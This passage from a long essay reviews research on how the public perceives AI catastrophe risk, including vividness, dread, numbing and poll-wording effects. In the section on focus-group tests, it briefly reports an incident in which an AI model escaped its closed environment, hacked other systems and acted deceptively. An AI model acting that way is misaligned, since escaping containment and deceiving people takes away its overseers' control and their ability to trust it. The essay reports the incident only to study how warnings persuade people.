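The true effect may be smaller still. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported no significant effect without giving the figures. They consider publication bias unlikely, but their test for it narrowly missed significance. Most of the experiments concerned products or health and measured attitudes and intentions, so they don't directly show how vividness affects the probability that people assign to a disaster. The effect on attitudes was weaker when the topic was negative, as AI catastrophe is.

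Vivid language can even make a message less persuasive. In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) had people encounter messages on social issues seemingly by accident, so they had no particular reason to listen. The vivid messages were less memorable and less persuasive than the plain ones, apparently because the colourful language and examples distracted from the argument. Someone scrolling past a warning about AI is in much the same position, but the finding may not apply to jurors, who have to pay attention.

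People also seem to misjudge how vividness affects them. In two experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages didn't change their attitudes any more than plain ones did. People's reports of how much a story moved them are therefore weak evidence that it changed their minds.

### How one warning becomes many

A single vivid message may do little, but people usually hear a warning more than once. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief about a risk can spread through repetition. As people repeat a fear, the danger becomes easier to recall, so more people believe the warning and pass it on. Some repeat it because they take other people's concern as evidence. Others keep their doubts quiet to avoid disapproval, which makes the concern look more widespread than it is.

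People can go wrong in this process by counting the same evidence many times. A voter who saw Jacob Coxon's resignation post in ten places had heard only one researcher's warning, and ten independent warnings would have deserved more weight.

*Availability Cascades* counts as costly errors the alarms over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump, and Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. But Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns can also do good. They propose insulating officials from sudden public demands and giving the public an accessible scientific database about risks. A database would help less with AI than with Alar, because informed people disagree about the risks of AI.

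The same process could spread dismissal. If people expect ridicule for taking AI catastrophe seriously, they may keep their worries to themselves, and everyone else will take their silence as reassurance. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What* that availability and cascades together help explain why different groups and countries fear different risks. Two communities with the same evidence about AI could therefore reach different conclusions if each kept hearing different examples.

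### Disasters without a precedent

If people judge danger by the examples they can recall, they are likely to underrate a disaster that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman report that Robert Kates observed a similar pattern when he studied flood plains in 1962. Managers seemed to worry only about losses up to the size of those from the largest recent flood, and they found it hard to imagine a flood unlike any that had already occurred.

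The same argument appears in debates about AI. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk, records the claim that people become complacent when no catastrophe has happened before. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the European think tank CFG and two partner organisations, says that extinction warnings have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people can't relate them to anything in their own lives.

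AI catastrophe is unusual among unprecedented disasters because most people have seen one in a film. Tversky and Kahneman thought many of their readers would remember that nuclear war seemed more likely after they watched a film about one that started by accident. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records two speakers who argue that a century of fiction about robot takeovers has taught people to fear AI, so their fear isn't based on an assessment of the actual risk. Fiction may explain some people's fear, but that doesn't show whether the danger is real, since people can learn about a real danger even from a bad film.

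Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025) propose in *Imagining the Future* that when people judge a new risk, such as the advent of AI, they recall experiences that resemble it and use them to imagine it happening. In their 2020 survey of 4,525 Americans about COVID, people who had recently been in hospital for something else estimated on average that 11.8% of infected people would die, compared with 7.9% among everyone else. Scientists at the time put the figure at about 0.68%.

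In a later experiment about cyberattacks, participants were prompted to recall identity theft, financial trouble or the loss of a loved one. Recalling identity theft, which they considered the most similar to a cyberattack, raised their estimates the most. Recalling the loss of a loved one had no clear effect overall, but it did raise the estimates of people who saw it as relatively similar to a cyberattack.

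Films might work like these memories, although Bordalo and colleagues tested only real experiences. In their theory, a memory can also lower an estimate by making something more relevant harder to recall, so fiction could contribute to either error. A viewer who knows that *The Terminator* is fiction might think of it whenever someone mentions AI catastrophe and dismiss the whole subject without considering how real AI systems have behaved.

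### From executives' warnings to a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how audiences reacted to hearing about a real event. Engagious, a firm that tests messages, played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial while they listened to show their reactions.

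The July script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

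The August groups also brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. These groups found catastrophe more plausible than the July groups had, so thinking of science fiction evidently doesn't always lead people to dismiss a danger. But the participants may have mentioned these stories simply because the new script included the caveat that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood.

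That acknowledgment makes it harder to credit the incident for the change, because a speaker who admits that a claim sounds like a film may seem more trustworthy. Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with a more successful one that it is dehumanizing. It didn't randomly assign people to scripts, and the groups met weeks apart, with new AI news in between. Focus groups are small, and the firm published neither their sizes nor the dial scores. The tests suggest that a real incident persuades people whom executives can't, but a proper experiment would have to change only that part of the script.

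In July, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

### Is it a bias to learn from an incident?

Some of the change in August looks like sound learning. People who had thought an AI system escaping its environment was pure fiction learned that it could happen, and one case is enough to show that. One case is much weaker evidence of how often escapes happen, because news reports rarely mention the times when AI systems don't escape.

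The invented three-step story shows how much an incident should change a person's estimate. She began by giving the first step, a system escaping, a 30% chance and the whole story a 1.5% chance. If she learns that a system has escaped, the first step becomes certain and her estimate for the whole story rises to 5%. If the hacking also persuades her that the second step has a 70% chance, her estimate rises to 7%. That is more than four times her original estimate, so a large change can be reasonable. But if she jumps to 50%, she has probably treated evidence about the early steps as evidence about the last one. A person who already expected such escapes should hardly change her estimate.

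Films encourage a related mistake. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who notices that nearly all the suicidal patients he can remember were severely depressed, and concludes that a depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide. He has overlooked the many depressed patients who never do. Similarly, most films about an AI takeover may include a machine that escapes human control, but we can't infer from this how often an escape would lead to a takeover.

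A talk can change people's estimates without any new incident. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event that combined a talk about AI existential risk with a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more, and those whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence. The paper interprets the second pattern as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. Both patterns are consistent with learning, since newcomers have the most to learn, but also with people being swayed by a compelling story that was new to many of them.

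How long a change in belief lasts would help show whether people learned something from a story or were only affected by its vividness. Tversky and Kahneman point out that an accident seems more likely for a while after we pass an overturned car, and then the feeling fades although we have learned nothing new. If the people who heard about Hugging Face still found catastrophe plausible months later, that would suggest they had learned something from the story. Engagious reports no follow-up interviews.

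## What does dread add to the judgment of a risk?

Memorable examples can't explain every difference in how people judge dangers. Car crashes kill and injure far more people than nuclear power does, and everyone has heard of many crashes, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues studied which features of a hazard make it feel risky, using an approach psychologists call the psychometric method.

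### Nine scales and two dimensions

Fischhoff and Slovic's team asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies. Participants judged the overall risk or benefit of each one and said how much safer it would have to be to become acceptable. They then rated all 30 on nine scales from 1 to 7. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. Seven of the nine scales show how differently people see nuclear power and bicycles:

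| Scale | Nuclear power | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.08 | 1.82 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.19 | 5.42 |
| Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | 5.97 | 2.33 |
| People think about it calmly (1) to with dread (7) | 5.28 | 1.61 |
| A mishap is certain not to kill (1) to certain to kill (7) | 5.71 | 3.42 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.73 | 6.42 |
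| Those exposed know the risk precisely (1) to not at all (7) | 3.59 | 2.22 |

The other two scales covered how soon the harm occurs and how well science understands it.

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For example, people usually rate hazards they can't control as involuntary too. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, combines such related scales into a few dimensions, and two dimensions captured 84% of the variation in the 2013 ratings. One is dread, which is high for hazards that feel involuntary, uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power had the most extreme score of all 30 items on four of the five dread scales. In 1978 it also stood out as unfamiliar, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth on that dimension. Bicycles are low on dread and considered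 old and well understood.

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reported that dread mattered most for policy. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risks reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. The evidence from 2013 is weaker, as Fox-Glassman and Weber found that a hazard's position on the dread dimension didn't significantly predict how much risk people would accept from it. The correlations between how risky people considered a hazard and how much they wanted its safety improved were 0.19 and 0.25, neither of them significant, compared with 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups studied in 1978.

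But some of the 2013 answers are hard to believe. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list and were content with that risk, yet they wanted skiing made seven to twelve times safer. The question may have confused them. It also asked how much safer a hazard should be, and someone can want a hazard made safer without wanting the government to do it.

### Driving instead of flying

Dread can change what people do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a while, although driving is more dangerous per mile. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that 1,595 people died on the roads over the next 12 months trying to avoid the risk of flying, about six times the 256 people killed on the four hijacked planes.

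Gigerenzer first checked whether Americans drove more after the September 11 attacks. Before the attacks, they were driving 0.9% more than a year earlier, and in the three months from October the increase was 2.8%. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, the increase went from 1% to 5.2%. To estimate how many fatal crashes to expect each month, he took that month's average from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, because 2001 had already been running slightly above average. Over the 12 months after the attacks, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 additional deaths. After a year, both driving and fatal crashes returned to normal.

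His first paper on the subject, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), covered only three months and put the toll at 353 deaths. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) describe the dispute that followed in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*. In 2009, Su and colleagues pointed out that American driving had grown by about 2.9% in a typical year since 1970, so the increase in late 2001 was not unusual. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had also increased, and they suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

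Gigerenzer and a colleague replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving per person had risen by 27.2 miles in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving rose most in states with many miles of highway per person, and deaths rose where driving did, whether or not the state was near New York. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009), Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and up to 2,300 in all. The extra deaths therefore look real, but the monthly estimates for the same period differ almost threefold. Fear may not explain all the extra deaths, since new security checks had also made flying slower.

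People elsewhere reacted differently. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005) found that Spaniards avoided trains after the Madrid bombings of 2004 but didn't drive more, and no extra road deaths followed. After the London bombings of 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer journeys on the underground than expected and 10.6% more by bicycle. They also found 214 more cycling casualties than expected in the second half of that year, presumably mostly injuries, and no detectable increase in car casualties. The harm that dread causes seems to depend on what people can switch to.

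The Americans who drove instead of flying made what can fairly be called a mistake, even though they couldn't know that no more hijackings were coming. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that attacks on the scale of September 11 would have had to happen about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving, and few of those drivers can have expected attacks that often.

### Where AI sits on the map

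Human extinction, whatever its cause, would get the highest possible scores for being fatal and for killing many people at once. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically new and hard to control, and associates both features with higher perceived risk. That association may not hold for newness. In the 2013 ratings, people judged less familiar hazards to be less risky than equally dreaded ones they knew better.

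The most detailed comparison of experts and the public comes from Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They gave 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, on six-point scales that the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. The likelihood ratings are therefore not probabilities. Overall, the public saw more risk in AI than the experts did (35 against 19) and less benefit (−5 against 15). Three of the statements matter most here:

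| Within ten years, AI ... | Group | Likelihood | Personal risk | Negative (−100) to positive (+100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | Public | −20 | 42 | −43 |
| | Experts | −76 | 31 | −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | Public | 18 | 57 | −46 |
| | Experts | −24 | 44 | −51 |
| supervises our private life | Public | 56 | 67 | −51 |
| | Experts | 61 | 65 | −67 |

The public considered both the destruction of humanity and the loss of human control much more likely than the experts did. Yet the public rated the personal risk from AI destroying humanity well below the risk from AI supervising their private lives, perhaps because they thought destruction was unlikely. But that can't explain the last column, where people had to assume that the development had come true and the public still rated surveillance as slightly worse than the end of humanity.

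Hardly anyone can really believe that. A typical participant finished the whole survey in about ten minutes, and the public's answers stayed closer to the middle of the scale than the experts' did on most subjects. Different people also rated different statements, so few would have compared these two directly. Scales like these may be bad at registering the worst outcomes. The expert figures have problems too, since only about 25 experts rated each statement, most of the experts worked in Germany, and 11 of the 119 said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

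*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the public's answers, found that perceived risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the differences in how positively people rated the 71 statements. Expected likelihood had no significant relation to those ratings. This is not necessarily probability neglect, because people told to assume that something happens should ignore how likely it is.

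*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) used a related approach. Participants rated their concern about 12 named types of AI risk. They then rated the riskiness of ten realistic AI applications without being told the dangers, because people may judge a concrete case differently from an abstract description. Concern and perceived risk differ from dread, though, and apparently nobody has yet asked people to rate extinction by AI on the dread scale, so the claim that people dread it is an inference from the kind of hazard it is.

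### Why the largest harms may not move people

Slovic has also studied psychic numbing, his term for the indifference people can feel toward enormous harms. On his account, the first death in a disaster affects us strongly and each further death affects us less, until we can hardly feel the difference between 100,000 deaths and 200,000. In a 1997 experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people judged programmes that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees by supplying clean water. They were keener to help when the refugees came from a camp of 11,000 than from a camp of 250,000.

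In a better-known study from 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave an average of $2.38 to help one named girl in Mali, but $1.14 when they read statistics about millions of hungry people. A large replication in 2023 found no such difference. People may still be insensitive to numbers, but a single victim's story doesn't reliably overcome that.

Dread and numbing can both occur, even though dread makes mass death feel worse and numbing makes it feel less bad than the numbers imply. A crash that kills 300 people can frighten us more than 300 accidents that kill one person each, while a disaster that kills two billion people frightens us little more than one that kills one billion.

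Extinction differs from other disasters in more than its death toll, because nobody would be left to recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, reports how about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States responded to a version of this comparison in which the lesser catastrophe killed 80% of humanity.

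Most people thought extinction should be prevented, but most also saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that killed 80% of people than between that catastrophe and extinction. In the basic version of the question, fewer than a quarter of the British participants agreed with Parfit that the second difference is greater. More than two in five agreed when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and about three-quarters did when they were told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and far better future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually think about the immediate deaths and don't consider the long term unless prompted.

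The majority is right that the first step is worse if only people now living count, because the first step kills 6.4 billion of the eight billion people alive and the second kills the other 1.6 billion. Parfit's answer depends on giving weight to people who would never be born, and philosophers disagree about whether to do that. A voter who treats extinction as little worse than a catastrophe with survivors may therefore not feel the difference, or she may have considered Parfit's view and rejected it.

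### Do people avoid thinking about it?

Another explanation for indifference is that death is too unpleasant to think about. This idea often draws on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people reminded of death first push the thought away and later defend their culture and beliefs more strongly, because these give them a sense of lasting beyond death.

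Most experiments have tested the second part. In a 1994 study, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic author more strongly. A 2010 review of 277 experiments found a fairly large average effect. Many Labs 4, a later project, repeated the 1994 study with 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories and found no effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers.

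Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and said that the effect appeared in the laboratories that had followed both the plan and the advice. Other researchers reanalysed the data in many ways and found that most of the results still counted against an effect. The 277 earlier experiments are weak evidence for the effect, because journals tend to publish positive results.

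This failure weakens the theory, but Many Labs 4 measured patriotism, so we can't use it to judge whether people avoid warnings about extinction. Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero studied avoidance more directly in 2017, when they asked people in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know their future. Between 85% and 90% would not want to know about coming misfortunes, such as when their partner would die. However, people could do nothing about those events, while an AI catastrophe is uncertain and they might still prevent it. Jacob Coxon's resignation post also reached a huge audience. Some people surely avoid AI warnings, but nobody has shown that fear of death is why the warnings fail to move them.

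### Is dread a mistake?

Sunstein thinks much of what people call dread is probability neglect, and that governments should respond to citizens' values without adopting their errors. He also doubts that the features on the psychometric scales are as clear as they look. For instance, whether a risk is voluntary often depends on how much it would cost to avoid. Someone can escape polluted city air by moving away, but we call the risk involuntary because moving is expensive.

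Slovic takes a more favourable view of lay judgment. He accepts that lay people sometimes lack information, but thinks their idea of risk is richer than the experts'. In his view, it includes legitimate concerns that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as who chose the risk, who profits from it and whether those exposed can protect themselves. But he regards the numbing of feeling as a moral failure, and wants laws and institutions to make up for it.

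*Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, Slovic and two others, argues that people's fears express their views about how society should be organised. Egalitarians tend to fear nuclear power and pollution, while people who value hierarchy and free markets tend to dismiss those dangers. According to the review, officials who treat such fears as errors and leave the decision to experts are settling a political disagreement without admitting that it exists. Sunstein replied that culture mostly influences fear by affecting which examples people hear and whom they believe. Those influences can also lead people to get the facts wrong, since whether a reactor will leak doesn't depend on anyone's worldview.

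Sunstein's argument seems stronger for the Americans who drove instead of flying after September 11. They presumably wanted to arrive alive, and on average driving made that less likely, so their choice failed by their own standard. Slovic's argument seems stronger for someone who objects that a few companies are exposing everyone to a danger that nobody else agreed to. She could accept the superforecasters' 0.38% and still object, just as a homeowner can object to a neighbour storing explosives without thinking they will probably go off. Her objection has limits, because every driver also imposes a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and delaying a useful technology deprives people of its benefits without asking them.

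Dread ratings can't show which kind of fear a person has. In the 2013 data, the hazards people saw as involuntary were largely those they saw as uncontrollable, which also tended to be catastrophic and dreaded. An experiment could separate these kinds of fear by describing the same AI risk, with the same stated probability, to two groups and telling one that the people exposed had voted to accept it. If that group were much less opposed, consent would be part of what people cared about. If both groups were equally opposed, and remained so even when the stated probability was a hundred times lower, Sunstein's explanation would fit better.

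## What do lay people believe about AI catastrophe, and how stable are their answers?

Pollsters usually ask people how concerned they are about AI catastrophe, and rarely ask how likely they think it is. In September 2026, amid warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University asked a national sample of Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the resulting report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% had little or no concern. Roser (2026), in the Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

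That fairly describes anyone who gives the event some chance, whether that chance is one in ten or one in a million. Concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 could sensibly be very concerned. Another person might put it at 20% but be resigned to it and answer that they aren't concerned at all. We therefore can't infer a probability from the 73%.

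### How much the wording matters

Other pollsters have asked about the same fear in different words. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race", and asked 1,989 adults the same question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey with almost identical wording. Two polls asked about likelihood instead. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023, and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters.

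| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction by AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | 22% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| MarketingProfs, late 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
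| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

In the rows about concern, the share of people who are worried falls until 2024 and then doubles. Part of the rise is probably real, but "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end", so more people can agree with it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is a better guide to change because the same firm did the polling in both 2023 and 2026. Over that period, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates were far more worried than either group, the overall figure in 2026 must have been well below 73%.

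The same comparison shows that only liberals became more worried, which opened a political gap where there had been almost none. Both political groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so the events alone can't explain the difference. The groups may have heard about different events, or trusted their sources to different degrees.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents. Roser leaves out polls of online volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3% did. He compares five surveys that used random samples, and in each, more Americans were negative than positive about AI in general. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the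 middle option. It therefore seems reliable that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, even though the percentages depend on the answer options.

The opinions described above are also those of Americans. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

Some of the 73% may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own, because a question about "human survival" doesn't distinguish between the two. When the Quinnipiac pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many evidently fear both, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

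Two of these polls count against the prediction that regular chatbot users will underweight the danger because they have seen no disaster. In an early YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the 2024 survey, concern was also higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, at 49%. Neither poll shows that using AI makes people worry. Frequent users may be younger or follow AI news more closely, and people who become less worried with use could still be more worried than those who never think about the subject.

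### Likely, but not a priority

Few people treat AI as an urgent political problem. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% thought extinction was likely and also named AI, so most of those who named it must have had another reason, such as concern about jobs.

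The headline's claim that these voters don't care goes too far, because the question allowed only two answers and people can care about many more problems. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 1,119 adults could name many issues as among the most important to their vote. In that poll, 35% included AI, far fewer than included the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) or the war with Iran (64%). Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives a nearly identical figure for the economy, which 84% of registered voters called very important.

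We can't tell how much of the difference between 6% and 35% comes from the question and how much from the four months between the polls, when the news was full of warnings about AI. Neither poll asked which AI problem people had in mind.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. For example, the magazine reports that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, which AI already affects most. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worries that AI will become a leading issue only after a crisis. Voters would then be behaving much like the flood-plain managers who planned only for floods as large as the last one.

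Other explanations are more sympathetic to voters. A voter may expect extinction in the distant future, since The Argument's question apparently set no date. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but only 9% thought so for the next ten. A voter may also see no difference between the candidates on AI, or doubt that any government could prevent the disaster.

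Or people may use "likely" loosely. YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% said that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The figures were 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God, and 25% for an alien invasion. We don't see a quarter of Americans living as if they expect aliens to exterminate them, so many respondents probably call an outcome "somewhat likely" when they can imagine it happening.

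A large group calls a frightening outcome likely but gives it little attention, which isn't what probability neglect would lead us to expect. The same public strongly supports precautions when pollsters bring them up. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, 47% want the companies to slow down, and another 30% want them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. These answers don't show that people expect a catastrophe, because even the sceptics in Engagious' July focus groups supported regulation.

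### Two per cent, or one in 30 million

Asking for a number should remove the ambiguity of words like "concerned" and "likely". When the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the organisers changed the question. They first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X".

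| Median estimate, by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The ratio for AI is 600,000 (2% divided by 1 in 30 million). With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

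How the public compares with the forecasters, who gave percentages, also depends on the answer format. The graduates' estimate of 2% was about five times the superforecasters' 0.38% and slightly below the AI experts' 3%. Their estimate of 1 in 30 million was less than a hundred-thousandth of the superforecasters' figure. Campaigners on either side could therefore cite the same 912 people as proof that the public agrees with the experts or that it thinks the idea is absurd.

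It is unclear what caused the drop, because the organisers made two changes at once. One was the format. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where the numbers are rarely below 1%, and few will think to type 0.0001. Someone who wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" may write 1% or 2%. The same person might write 1 in 10 million when asked for "1 in X", a format people mostly see in connection with lotteries and freak accidents.

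The other change was the list of examples, which may have acted as an anchor, meaning a number that pulls people's answers towards it whether or not it is relevant. After reading about lightning and presidents, people might think that a rare event ought to have a number in the millions. In that case, the examples probably made the answers worse. But the list may also have given people something to compare such small risks with, which Kunreuther's insurance experiments suggested they need. If so, the second set of answers may be closer to what people believe.

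An experiment with four randomly assigned groups could separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in "1 in X", and one group in each pair would see the examples. If both groups with examples gave tiny estimates and both groups without them gave large ones, the difference would be due to the examples. A fifth group could see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die, to test for anchoring. Random assignment would also address a smaller problem, that the graduates had already answered once before they saw the new question.

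For now, neither figure should be treated as the true one. Anyone who wants to express a small chance as a whole percentage will answer with something near 2%, whatever they know about AI, so the closeness of that figure to the experts' 3% is little reason to prefer it. The 1 in 30 million figure implies that AI is a hundred times less likely to end humanity this century than lightning is to kill a given person, which is a confident claim about a technology most people say they worry about.

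Experts may also be sensitive to the format, though probably less so, since many of them already had a number in mind. But a much smaller effect could still change their estimate a lot. If switching formats lowered the AI experts' estimate by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the effect on the public, their 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

### An argument about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls run in 2024 by AI Impacts, the group behind the large survey of AI researchers. The polls included about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

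The first estimates were high, with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. They aren't comparable with the graduates' 2%, because this question was conditional on advanced AI being built and covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Participants answered by typing in a box, moving a slider or pressing a button marked with a range, and those who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suspects that buttons for "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. Nobody in these polls saw a list of rare events, so the response format alone seems able to change answers, though by much less than a factor of 600,000.

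Reading an argument for AI risk had little effect on average. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer, and the mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points. With 500 people, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. Some of the changes were presumably accidental. Participants who used a slider changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

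In an earlier round, the arguments had appeared to backfire. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Many of those who became less worried also said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts later noticed that each argument had counterarguments listed beneath it. In two later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 only about once in 80 tries. But AI Impacts compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments or not, so the polls could have differed in other ways. Even if the counterarguments were responsible, we can't say whether they corrected an excessive fear or just made readers think someone had refuted the argument. One commenter on the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether that would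 cancel the effect.

AI Impacts included a control argument whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The group introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI "might threaten humanity". Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. AI Impacts thought that overall its results looked a lot like those of the genuine arguments.

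With 500 people spread over eleven arguments, each argument had only about 45 readers, so the exact rankings are unreliable. All the arguments also scored between 2 and 3 for how compelling they were, which left little room for any to stand out. Still, if people can't tell an argument about extinction from one about songwriting, their ratings are nearly useless. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People may have read carelessly, or assumed that the pollster had a reason for calling something an argument for danger.

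The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument for raising estimates, although advocates rely on it constantly in public. It told people that experts give substantial credence to human extinction, "e.g. 5%". The median participant had started at 11%, so someone at that level who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. The result therefore doesn't show that people distrust experts.

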